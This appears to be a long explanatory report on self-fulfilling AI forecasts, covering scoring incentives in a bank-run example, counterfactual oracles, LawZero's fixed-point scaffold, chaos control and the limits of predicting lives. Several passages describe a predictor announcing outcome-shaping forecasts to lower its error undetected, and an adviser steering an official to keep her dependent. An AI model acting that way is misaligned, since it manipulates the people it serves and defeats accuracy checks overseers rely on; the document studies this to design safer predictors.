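If the designers score the AI by squared error, a forecast *p* of an event whose true chance is *q* has an expected error of

**q(1 − q) + (p − q)²**

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right. The second is the penalty for getting the chance wrong. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather can reduce only the second part, but the AI can also reduce the first, because *q* depends on what it announces. Its expected error is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, if it announces 20%, and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, if it announces 99%. Even an announcement of 61%, which would be 38 points too low once the run began, would have an expected error of 0.154, lower than the 0.16 for the correct answer of 20%.

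This incentive favours predictable outcomes, whether or not they are harmful. If the bank had only a 0.5% chance of failing when depositors stayed calm, announcing 0.5% would have an expected error of about 0.005, and the AI would do better by keeping them calm.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't generally help. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster who can't affect the outcome for reporting his true estimate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that such rules can still give one fixed point a strictly higher score than another. The designers could make 20% the better answer by deducting enough points every time a bank fails, but that would give the AI a goal concerning banks.

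The forecast with the lowest expected error needn't be a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the announced forecast is 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast. The only fixed point is 75%, but the lowest expected error comes from announcing about 83%, which makes the true chance about 77%. That forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the mismatch adds.

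One test for steering is whether the AI's answer would change if the world responded to it differently. By this test, an AI that announces 99% to reduce its error is steering. If depositors stopped reading the newspaper, the chance of failure would be 20% whatever the AI announced, and its best answer would change from 99% to 20%. The bank run therefore helps explain the answer, although the AI has no preference about banks or depositors. *Predictors as Agents* makes the same argument about powerful predictors in general: an accurate predictor has to announce a fixed point, and there will usually be several, probably with different scores.

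Checking the AI's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because its record would be almost perfect. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can actively shape the data while making predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

### Which training creates the incentive

Demski's story started an argument about whether an ordinary predictor would behave like this. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default a predictor would treat itself like any other object in the world, and that it couldn't know its own answer while working it out, so it couldn't pick one that would come true. Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models, and that a predictor with any model of itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to model itself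 as to make predictions.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that whether a predictor looks for fixed points depends on how it is trained. If its answers affect the data that its makers score it on, training will tend to reinforce whatever finds fixed points. If it learns only from data it can't affect, and its makers then stop updating it, it probably won't look for them. This seems right, because an AI that learns from old bank records can't improve its score by causing a bank run, however well it understands itself.

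Many companies do something in between, and regularly retrain a model on data gathered since its last release. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a fixed point if people's reactions are mild enough and the scoring rule meets certain conditions. In the coin example, the announcements would be 70%, 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%. They don't move towards the 83% that would have the lowest error, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new announcement will change it.

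Retraining can still end badly. Suppose that after a bad year the first version puts the bank's chance of failing at 35%. The newspaper prints this forecast, which causes a run. If the same happens at other banks, the records show that 99% of them fail, and every later version predicts 99%. This is undirected influence, because nobody kept any version because it caused runs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model whose error is highest after people react to its predictions.

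Demski pointed out in the discussion under John_Maxwell's post that the line between drifting into a fixed point and searching for one is blurry. He imagined a user who often asks the machine what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. The machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions, the user becomes more regular, and together they reach a fixed point that the learning algorithm wasn't searching for. If the machine learned to predict this drift, it would reach the fixed point sooner, and some of the search would happen inside it.

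The incentive is strongest when the makers score an AI on outcomes that its own answers influenced and adjust it to improve that score, or when they try several versions and keep the most accurate, which would be one that announced 99%. Consequence-invariance, LawZero's rule against training on the consequences of deployed answers, forbids both practices, even if the forecasting error is the only consequence anyone measures.

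### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random device occasionally destroys it before anyone reads it. The designers score the oracle only on those occasions, by comparing the destroyed answer with what happened. When people do read the answer, the score is the same whatever happens next, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best policy is always to report what would happen if nobody read its answer.

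If the bank has a 20% chance of failing when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle answers 20%. Printing that answer doesn't make it wrong. This kind of answer also helps people decide whether to act. An official deciding whether to evacuate needs to know how many people would die if she did nothing.

However, the oracle gets little feedback. If it answers one question a week and the device destroys 1 answer in 100, the designers can score it about once every two years. Each time the device destroys an answer, people have to manage without advice, and in a hurricane some could die as a result. The method also works only if people don't see an answer from another copy of the oracle. If two newspapers use copies and the device destroys only one copy's answer, the designers will score that copy on an outcome that the other copy influenced.

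Heitzig raises a more basic objection, that anyone who reads the answer knows the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. Suppose the bank has a 40% chance of failing when the newspaper prints nothing, because silence makes depositors nervous. The oracle truthfully answers 40%, the newspaper prints it, and depositors start a run. The bank will now almost certainly fail, although the oracle had no incentive to cause the run.

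### Choosing between fixed points in the open

LawZero wants its predictor to account for how people will react to its forecasts, but without gaining anything from the reaction. Fornasiere and colleagues would train it only on questions of the form "if you were to output *q*, how likely would this event be?", for many values of *q*. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat the announced value as an intervention, as if somebody had imposed it from outside, so that the announcement can change its estimates of the future but not of the past. Otherwise, a predictor with data showing it was usually right might treat its own announcement of 99% as evidence that the bank's accounts were already in a terrible state.

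For the bank, the predictor would estimate that announcing 20% leads to a 20% chance of failure, that announcing 50% leads to 99%, and so on. The scaffold then finds the announcements that match the chance of failure they lead to, which are 20% and 99%, and chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit. According to Heitzig, one criterion LawZero suggests is to prefer the answer with less predicted harm, which would select 20%. Choosing an answer because it helps keep the bank open is still steering, but towards a goal that people chose and can inspect.

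Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits to the least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, an AI following the rule would choose 20% over 99%, but it would also choose a self-fulfilling 40% chance of failure over a self-fulfilling 1% chance.

Sometimes any probability the scaffold could announce would be wrong once people reacted to it. Suppose the government supports the bank if the announced chance of failure is 30% or more. The actual chance is 5% with that support and 40% without it. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose an announcement that makes the mismatch roughly as small as possible. In whole percentages, that is 29%, which is 11 points too low. Announcing 30% would be 25 points too high, but it would probably save the bank. The scaffold's harm check might not block 29%, because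 the bank would be in no more danger than if the newspaper had printed nothing. The people who write the rules therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up for safety.

### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig worries that whatever rule an oracle uses to choose between fixed points is a lever it could learn to pull, and proposes that it report a set of values by a rule that leaves it no choice. A set qualifies if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of it, including no part at all. The oracle reports the smallest such set. To find it, the oracle starts with the probability that would result from no answer, adds the probability that would result if people heard that number, and continues until it finds nothing new. (Some cases need infinitely many steps, which Heitzig handles by rounding.)

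In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. The fixed points are 10%, 80% and 90%, and her chance is 40% if she gets no answer. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because reactions that start from 40% lead down towards 10%. A more even-handed version includes every fixed point and runs from 10% to 90%. If she were told that whole range, her chance would be about 41%.

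For the bank, the smallest set contains only 20% if its chance of failing with no announcement is also 20%. If that chance is 40%, the set contains 40% and 99%, since announcing "40%" would cause a run. Announcing "40% to 99%" would presumably cause one too. The oracle has made no choice that it could have used to serve a hidden goal, but it has left out the one answer that would have kept depositors calm.

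| | Answer and result if silence means a 20% chance of failure | Answer and result if silence means a 40% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor scored on actual outcomes | Announces 99%; chance becomes 99% | Announces 99%; chance becomes 99% |
| Counterfactual oracle | Announces 20%; chance is 20% | Announces 40%; chance becomes 99% |
| LawZero's scaffold, preferring less harm | Announces 20%; chance is 20% | Announces 20%; chance becomes 20% |
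| Smallest set | Announces 20%; chance is 20% | Announces 40% to 99%; chance becomes 99% |

LawZero's scaffold does best here because it is allowed to prefer that the bank survive, and because the example assumes that the predictor knows how depositors would react to every possible announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to answer such what-if questions accurately. Heitzig's oracle also needs accurate answers to them, but it can learn only from what happens after the report it actually makes. For example, if a newspaper has always printed 20%, there is no record of what would have happened if it had printed 99%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, though people may behave differently when their savings are at stake.

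## Chaos: limits on prediction and the use of small corrections

An adviser choosing an announcement to keep a bank open only has to predict what depositors will do over the next few days. Bringing about a particular outcome years away is much harder, because in many systems, which mathematicians call chaotic, small differences grow until they change almost everything. Nobody can choose a single answer that will reliably cause a particular distant event in a chaotic system, but someone who keeps watching and correcting the system may be able to control it with very little effort.

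### How small errors grow

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations that describe a fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same future. But the flow never settled into a repeating pattern, and starting points that differed imperceptibly could lead to very different flows. Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere behaves the same way, "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method" unless we know the present exactly. He could not tell how distant that was for real weather, and thought it might be anything from a few days to a few centuries.

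The same behaviour appears in a simple rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). On average, an error in *x* doubles at every step. An error of one millionth therefore grows to about a thousandth in 10 steps, and to the size of the whole range in about 20. Measuring *x* ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only about three steps, because three doublings multiply an error by eight.

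More generally, if an error starts at *ε* and grows exponentially at a rate *λ*, it reaches a size *Δ* that makes the forecast useless after a time

**T ≈ ln(*Δ*/*ε*) / *λ***

This time is the prediction horizon. It grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the measurement:

| Error in measuring *x* | Steps until the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | About 10 |
| One millionth | About 20 |
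| One billionth | About 30 |
| One trillionth | About 40 |

Suppose someone wants *x* to be above one half at step 50 and can nudge it once, now. Almost any nudge will change the value at step 50, but she would have to know *x* to about 15 decimal places to work out which nudges would put it above one half. Without that precision, she might as well choose at random. The storm adviser is probably in a similar position with the war three generations later.

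### Why better measurements help less and less with weather

Real weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests, because the atmosphere contains movements of many sizes. In Lorenz's three equations, a small error grows at the same rate however small it is. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster and spread from small movements to large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore gains less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, and each later one added half as much as the one before, even perfect measurements would add no more than ten days.

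*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) put the limit of skilful forecasts at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. It estimated that a tenfold reduction in the initial error would add up to five more days. In one test, the researchers made ten forecasts from starting conditions that differed by a tenth of the usual uncertainty. By day 15, the forecasts had diverged so much that each looked like a random sample of the weather at that time of year.

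*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had actually happened, and some of these forecasts kept a little skill for 33 days. Such starting conditions therefore exist, but Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find them, and they leave open whether anybody could find them in time to make a real forecast. If an effect can be traced only with hindsight, an AI can't foresee it well enough to aim an answer at it.

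GraphCast may also understate how fast small errors grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models generally lack the very fast growth of tiny errors, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast movements. They compared versions of another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, but small errors grew only slowly in it. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew quickly, more like in a conventional simulation, but it was skilful for only two days.

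### Holding a chaotic system in place

The adviser could not have chosen its evacuation advice to make two particular strangers marry. A matchmaker who talked to both of them every week would have a much better chance, because she could see how things were going and change what she said. Repeated correction works on chaotic systems too.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke noticed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that a chaotic system keeps passing close to states in which it could stay if nothing disturbed it, as a pencil could in principle balance on its point. Their method is to wait until the system is near one of these states, then cancel the remaining deviation with a tiny adjustment.

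For example, take the rule *x* → *rx*(1 − *x*), where *r* is a dial that somebody can turn slightly. At *r* = 3.9 the rule is chaotic, but it leaves one value, about 0.744, unchanged. This fixed point is unstable, since a small deviation switches sides and nearly doubles at each step. Close to the fixed point,

**next deviation ≈ −1.9 × (current deviation) + 0.19 × (change in *r*)**

To make the next deviation zero, the controller changes *r* by about ten times the current deviation. If *x* is 0.001 too high, she raises *r* by 0.01, to 3.91. The next value is then within about 0.00001 of the fixed point. Without the correction, it would have been 0.0019 away. She then returns *r* to 3.9 and corrects again when *x* begins to drift.

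Using such small corrections requires waiting. If *r* can change by no more than 0.01, the method works only when *x* is within about 0.001 of the fixed point, and *x* usually takes hundreds of steps to get that close. Ott and colleagues found in simulations that smaller corrections meant longer waits. Random noise could also push the system too far from the fixed point for the corrections to work, and the controller then had to wait for it to return.

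The controller doesn't need to know the system's equations, because a long enough record of measurements can reveal where the unstable states are and how the system moves near them. Experimenters used the method on a physical system later in 1990. Chaos can help the controller, because a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating patterns, and small adjustments are enough to switch between them. But Ott and colleagues did not expect small adjustments to create patterns very different from those already there, so the controller mostly chooses among things the system might have done anyway.

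### Reaching a target sooner

Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that a controller can shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to small changes to send it towards a target. With the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), starting points within a thousandth of each other spread over the whole range in about ten steps. A controller that can move *x* by up to a thousandth can therefore send it almost anywhere in that time.

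To land within a thousandth of the target with a single nudge, she would need to know *x* to about one millionth. If she could measure and nudge it at every step, knowing it to one ten-thousandth would be enough, because each nudge only has to correct the error that built up since the last one. Shinbrot and colleagues found that their own procedure, for systems that behave roughly like a one-variable rule, still worked despite noise.

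NASA had already used this kind of sensitivity. In 1982, controllers began using the spacecraft ISEE-3's leftover fuel to move it away from a balance point between the Earth and the Sun. After several passes by the Moon, it flew through the tail of the comet Giacobini–Zinner in 1985. The competing pulls of the Earth, Moon and Sun made its path very sensitive to small changes, so a little fuel could send it a long way. The controllers also knew the laws of gravity, could track the spacecraft, and could fire its thrusters again if it drifted off course.

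### Simulated control of the weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested repeated corrections on Lorenz's three equations. The equations' solutions form a butterfly shape when graphed, and the system circles one wing for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it on one wing. One simulation represented nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it.

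The controller made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any of them switched wings, the controller compared a forecast that switched with one that didn't, and used the difference to choose a series of small nudges. It then took new measurements and repeated the process. There were 40 runs for each setting, each lasting about 100 circuits of the butterfly.

With forecasts about four circuits long, the method worked well using nudges only about 3% as large as the typical measurement error. Random nudges were ineffective, and so were forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits, which often failed to predict a switch. Larger nudges didn't always help. The controller raised many false alarms, but small unnecessary nudges did little harm, and nudges that couldn't prevent a switch individually became effective as they accumulated. Sun, Miyoshi and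 Richard later used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger simplified model that they could observe only partly (*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, 2023).

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments of this kind used only such toy models. The paper tests the approach on an idealised tropical cyclone in a realistic atmospheric model. The controller received noisy measurements every hour, forecast one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. It could intervene up to 72 times. The storm weakened in five of the six settings, mainly because the controller removed moisture about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. Control failed in the setting that restricted the interventions most.

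The area treated each hour could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the sea. But removing that much vapour would require cutting evaporation there by 25–50%, which is not a small correction. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real storm. Their controller also used the same atmospheric model that generated the simulated storm, an advantage that real forecasters lack.

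Other attempts to move beyond toy models have run into practical problems. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) searched for interventions in a simulation based on real atmospheric conditions, but large interventions sometimes made the simulation fail. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes diverting dangerous weather with well-timed nudges ("Weather Jiu-Jitsu"), but describes calculating the best nudges with a full atmospheric model as impractical.

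*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models because they are much faster. The findings of Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason for caution. If an AI model underestimates how quickly tiny disturbances grow, it may predict the effect of a tiny nudge poorly, although AI and conventional models agree better about larger disturbances.

The evidence from field trials is weaker still. The United States tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding clouds with silver iodide in Project Stormfury, which ended in the early 1980s without reliable evidence that seeding worked. Japan's Moonshot programme is now studying ways to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (2026), a paper from the programme, describes a field demonstration that used satellite and radar data to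 guide seeding. These projects have to work out how to deliver the chosen nudge to the real atmosphere, a problem the simulations leave out.

### From weather to people

All these methods require the controller to observe the system repeatedly, predict what it will do next, and make another small correction when the prediction turns out slightly wrong. An AI adviser could make the observations and corrections more easily than a weather controller could. An official who consults it every day tells it what she has done since the last conversation, and each answer is a chance to influence her again. Giving an answer is also much easier than removing water vapour from a storm.

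A good short-range model is harder to get. Nobody has equations for an official like those for a spacecraft. Ott and colleagues' method doesn't need equations, but it does need a system that returns many times to nearly the same state and behaves the same way each time. Officials make hundreds of similar routine decisions, so an adviser might learn to predict those. But a city has few comparable hurricanes, and the official will have learned from the last one. An opponent who suspects manipulation may also deliberately change his behaviour.

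It is also unclear whether people and societies are chaotic in Lorenz's sense. Individual lives can be hard to predict simply because much of what shapes them is missing from the data. If a person's decisions aren't very sensitive to small changes, a small nudge won't have a large effect, but the adviser may be able to predict her decisions further ahead. A person who reliably follows advice is easy to steer even if her behavior isn't chaotic.

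The unpredictability of the distant future is a good reason to think that a single answer can't be chosen to bring about a war three generations later, but a much weaker reason to think that an adviser people consult every day couldn't steer them over a long period. An adviser that aimed to keep an official dependent on it would need to notice when she began relying on her own staff and predict which answer would bring her back, but it wouldn't need to foresee her whole career.

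## How well individual lives and social outcomes can be predicted

Predicting the official's whole career would be extremely hard, judging by how poorly researchers have predicted much simpler facts about people's lives. Forecasts of public events and of the average results of experiments have been considerably better. But to steer people, a system only has to predict what difference its answer will make, which can be easy even when it is very uncertain how their lives will turn out.

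### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of how predictable lives are, a contest to predict how families were doing when their child was 15. The contest used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned the parents at the child's birth and several times up to age nine, and later also questioned the children and their teachers.

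Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families. They had to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), eviction from the home, material hardship, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families so contestants could train their models, and kept the rest for scoring. 160 teams submitted valid entries. They all had the same data and chose their own methods, so one team's approach could not explain poor results across all the teams.

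The organisers scored each entry by its R² on families whose outcomes the contestants had never seen:

**R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)**

A perfect entry would score 1. An entry only as accurate as predicting the training-data average for every family would score 0, and a less accurate one would score below 0.

The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even these low figures overstate the reduction in typical error, because R² is based on squared errors. If predicting the average gave a typical error of one grade point, an R² of 0.2 would reduce it to about 0.89, and an R² of 0.05 would reduce it to about 0.97.

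The best entries were also only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables an expert chose. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This regression beat many entries, even though they could draw on thousands of variables. The teams' predictions were also so similar that combining them helped little. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

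A prediction can be useful even if its R² is low, particularly for rare events. Suppose 60 families in 1,000 will be evicted, and a model picks out 100 families, of which 24 will be evicted. The families it picked are six times as likely to be evicted as the others, so the list would be very useful to a charity or a predatory lender. But the model's R² is only about 0.06, because most of the families it picked will keep their homes and most of the evictions will happen to families it didn't pick.

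Salganik and colleagues warn that other outcomes, other data or shorter time gaps might give different results. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) has since tested nearly 500 outcomes, including education, finances, health and social relationships, by training thousands of models for each. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and the best models were again little better than an extremely simple benchmark.

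### Why the errors persist

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the contest's best model had predicted. They also divided prediction error into two parts.

Irreducible error is the error that remains even with the best possible model of a given set of inputs. If two children gave identical answers to every survey question, any model has to make the same prediction for both. If one gets a grade average of 2.0 and the other gets 3.0, the best prediction is 2.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 for each child. A model that predicts 2.7 has an average squared error of 0.29. The extra 0.04 is learning error, which a better method or more training data could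 remove.

Some irreducible error comes from events that happen after the data are collected. A boy whom Lundberg and colleagues call Charles attended an online school from the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term the survey happened to cover, he worked in the basement instead and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but his was 1.75. No survey at age nine could have recorded his move to the basement. His mother eventually noticed and sent him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

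Other causes existed at age nine, but the survey had no questions about them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Her average was 0.71 points higher than predicted. In the survey, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, but the lowest option was "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, less than half what the model had predicted.

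These stories are plausible, but a bad year is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Many children lose a parent or play video games and still do well at school, so recording these things for every child might not have improved the predictions much. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that they thought would have helped greatly. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error was irreducible.

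Learning error is hard to remove too. Even if an expert could narrow the 12,942 variables down to 1,000, a model with an effect for each variable and an interaction for each pair would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from the contest's 2,121 families. Following more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error, but the model would then have even more to learn from the same families. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low predictability to be normal for surveys like this one, with possible exceptions when the time gap is very short or when a past outcome predicts the future one well.

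In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to calling such errors irreducible, because an outcome that is unpredictable from one set of data may be predictable from another. They prefer to separate epistemic error, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from true randomness. Nobody can measure aleatoric error directly, because nobody knows what people will be able to record or compute in future. They conclude that we should say only how predictable an outcome is with current data and technology.

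The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a particular set of inputs. But Yan and Rahal's point matters for AI advisers, whose inputs may be very different from a survey's. For example, if Charles had been using an AI assistant for his homework every day, it could have detected within a week that he had stopped doing his homework.

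### When people copy one another

When people in a large group decide independently, their quirks often average out, which makes social outcomes easier to predict. This doesn't happen when they copy one another.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between the worlds showed how much success depended on chance.

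When people could see others' choices, the gap between hits and flops grew, and it became harder to predict which songs would be hits. Making the download counts more prominent strengthened both effects. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After thousands of listeners, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If 10,000 listeners had tossed coins instead, its share would almost certainly have been between 48% and 52%. But the outcome in the first model is also easy to influence. Someone who gave the first song eight fake downloads at the start would raise its expected final share from 50%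 to 90%. She still couldn't predict the final share, but she would have a good idea of how much difference she had made.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, looked for a similar limit on Twitter by trying to predict how widely posts would spread. Their best models used extensive data about the users, the content and the success of earlier posts, but explained less than half of the variation (R² below 0.5). In simulations, much better predictions were possible only with almost perfect knowledge of a very uniform system. Even slight uncertainty about the quality of what was spreading lowered the achievable accuracy considerably.

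### Better predictions from richer records

Government records may reveal more than surveys. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used day-by-day Danish registers covering about six million people. They turned each person's diagnoses, jobs, pay and changes of address from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of events, and trained a model called life2vec on these sequences, much as others train language models on sentences. They then used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years.

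Savcisens and colleagues' model, life2vec, scored 0.41 on a measure where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. This was 11% better than the other methods they tried. They contrast this with the Fragile Families result and conclude that accurate predictions about individuals are possible.

Others doubted that the result meant so much. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78% accurate, but this figure comes from a sample in which half the people had died. In the real population, very few people of that age die within four years. If 1 in 100 did, predicting that everyone would survive would be 99% accurate. If life2vec were right about 78.8% of both those who died and those who survived, then out of 100,000 people it would correctly flag 788 who would die and wrongly flag about 21,000 who would survive. Someone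 it flagged would therefore have a 96% chance of surviving.

Salganik told the magazine that it was hard to judge how well the model did, though it was clearly better than assuming that everyone survives. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician, pointed out that actuaries estimate each person's level of risk instead of predicting whether that person will die. Life2vec looks more impressive when used that way, because in the same example the people it flagged would be about 13 times as likely to die as the people it didn't. An insurer could make a lot of money from this, even though nearly everyone flagged would survive. Sune Lehmann, one of life2vec's creators, told Communications of the ACM that he had spent his winter holiday correcting misconceptions after a newspaper claimed that the model could predict a person's death with eerie precision.

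Life2vec also had an easier task than the Fragile Families contestants in some ways. Serious illness often appears in medical records before it kills someone, and the model did better for people with more recorded health events. Registers are less helpful when they don't include the cause of an outcome. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes a similar model trained on about 19 million life sequences. The model scored 0.57 at predicting who would have a child, compared with 0.55 for a combination of more conventional methods.

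*LifeSentence* (2026) reports more encouraging results from long-running surveys. Given part of a person's history, its model correctly predicted both the next major event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best method. But predicting the next event is a much shorter-range task than predicting a 15-year-old's grades from what people said when he was nine. Some events, such as finishing school, also follow a fairly standard timetable.

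### AI in forecasting contests

AI has improved quickly in forecasting contests, which ask about public events, usually a few weeks or months ahead. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. According to the forum post *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on one leaderboard in October 2025, while superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier contests) scored 0.081.

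By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs this leaderboard, thought the gap had probably closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

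In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where 0 would be a tie, up from −20.03 in the spring of 2025. The margin of error was large enough that the bots may have been just as good. However, nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

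On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

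These contests show that AI is now about as good as very good human forecasters at short-range questions. They don't show that it can do much better, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. The contests also provide little evidence about forecasts of the distant future, because there hasn't been time to check any.

### Averages are easier than individuals

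Language models can also predict how people will respond to an experiment, at least on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simulated Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Models tend to exaggerate the size of such effects, but someone choosing the most persuasive of several messages may only need to know which effect is largest.

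Predicting how one person differs from another is much harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, politics and money. They then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

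| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 63% on accuracy because near misses count for a lot, so an accuracy of 75% is only 12 points better than chance. Most of that improvement came from knowing how people in general respond. Information about each person improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but the correlation was still low, at 0.197. Even after the best rescaling, it would correspond to an R² of only about 0.04, no better than the harder outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge.

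Earlier work had reported much higher correlations for digital twins, partly because it calculated them across different questions answered by the same person. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental appointments, so a twin can score well on that measure without capturing anything specific to the person it models.

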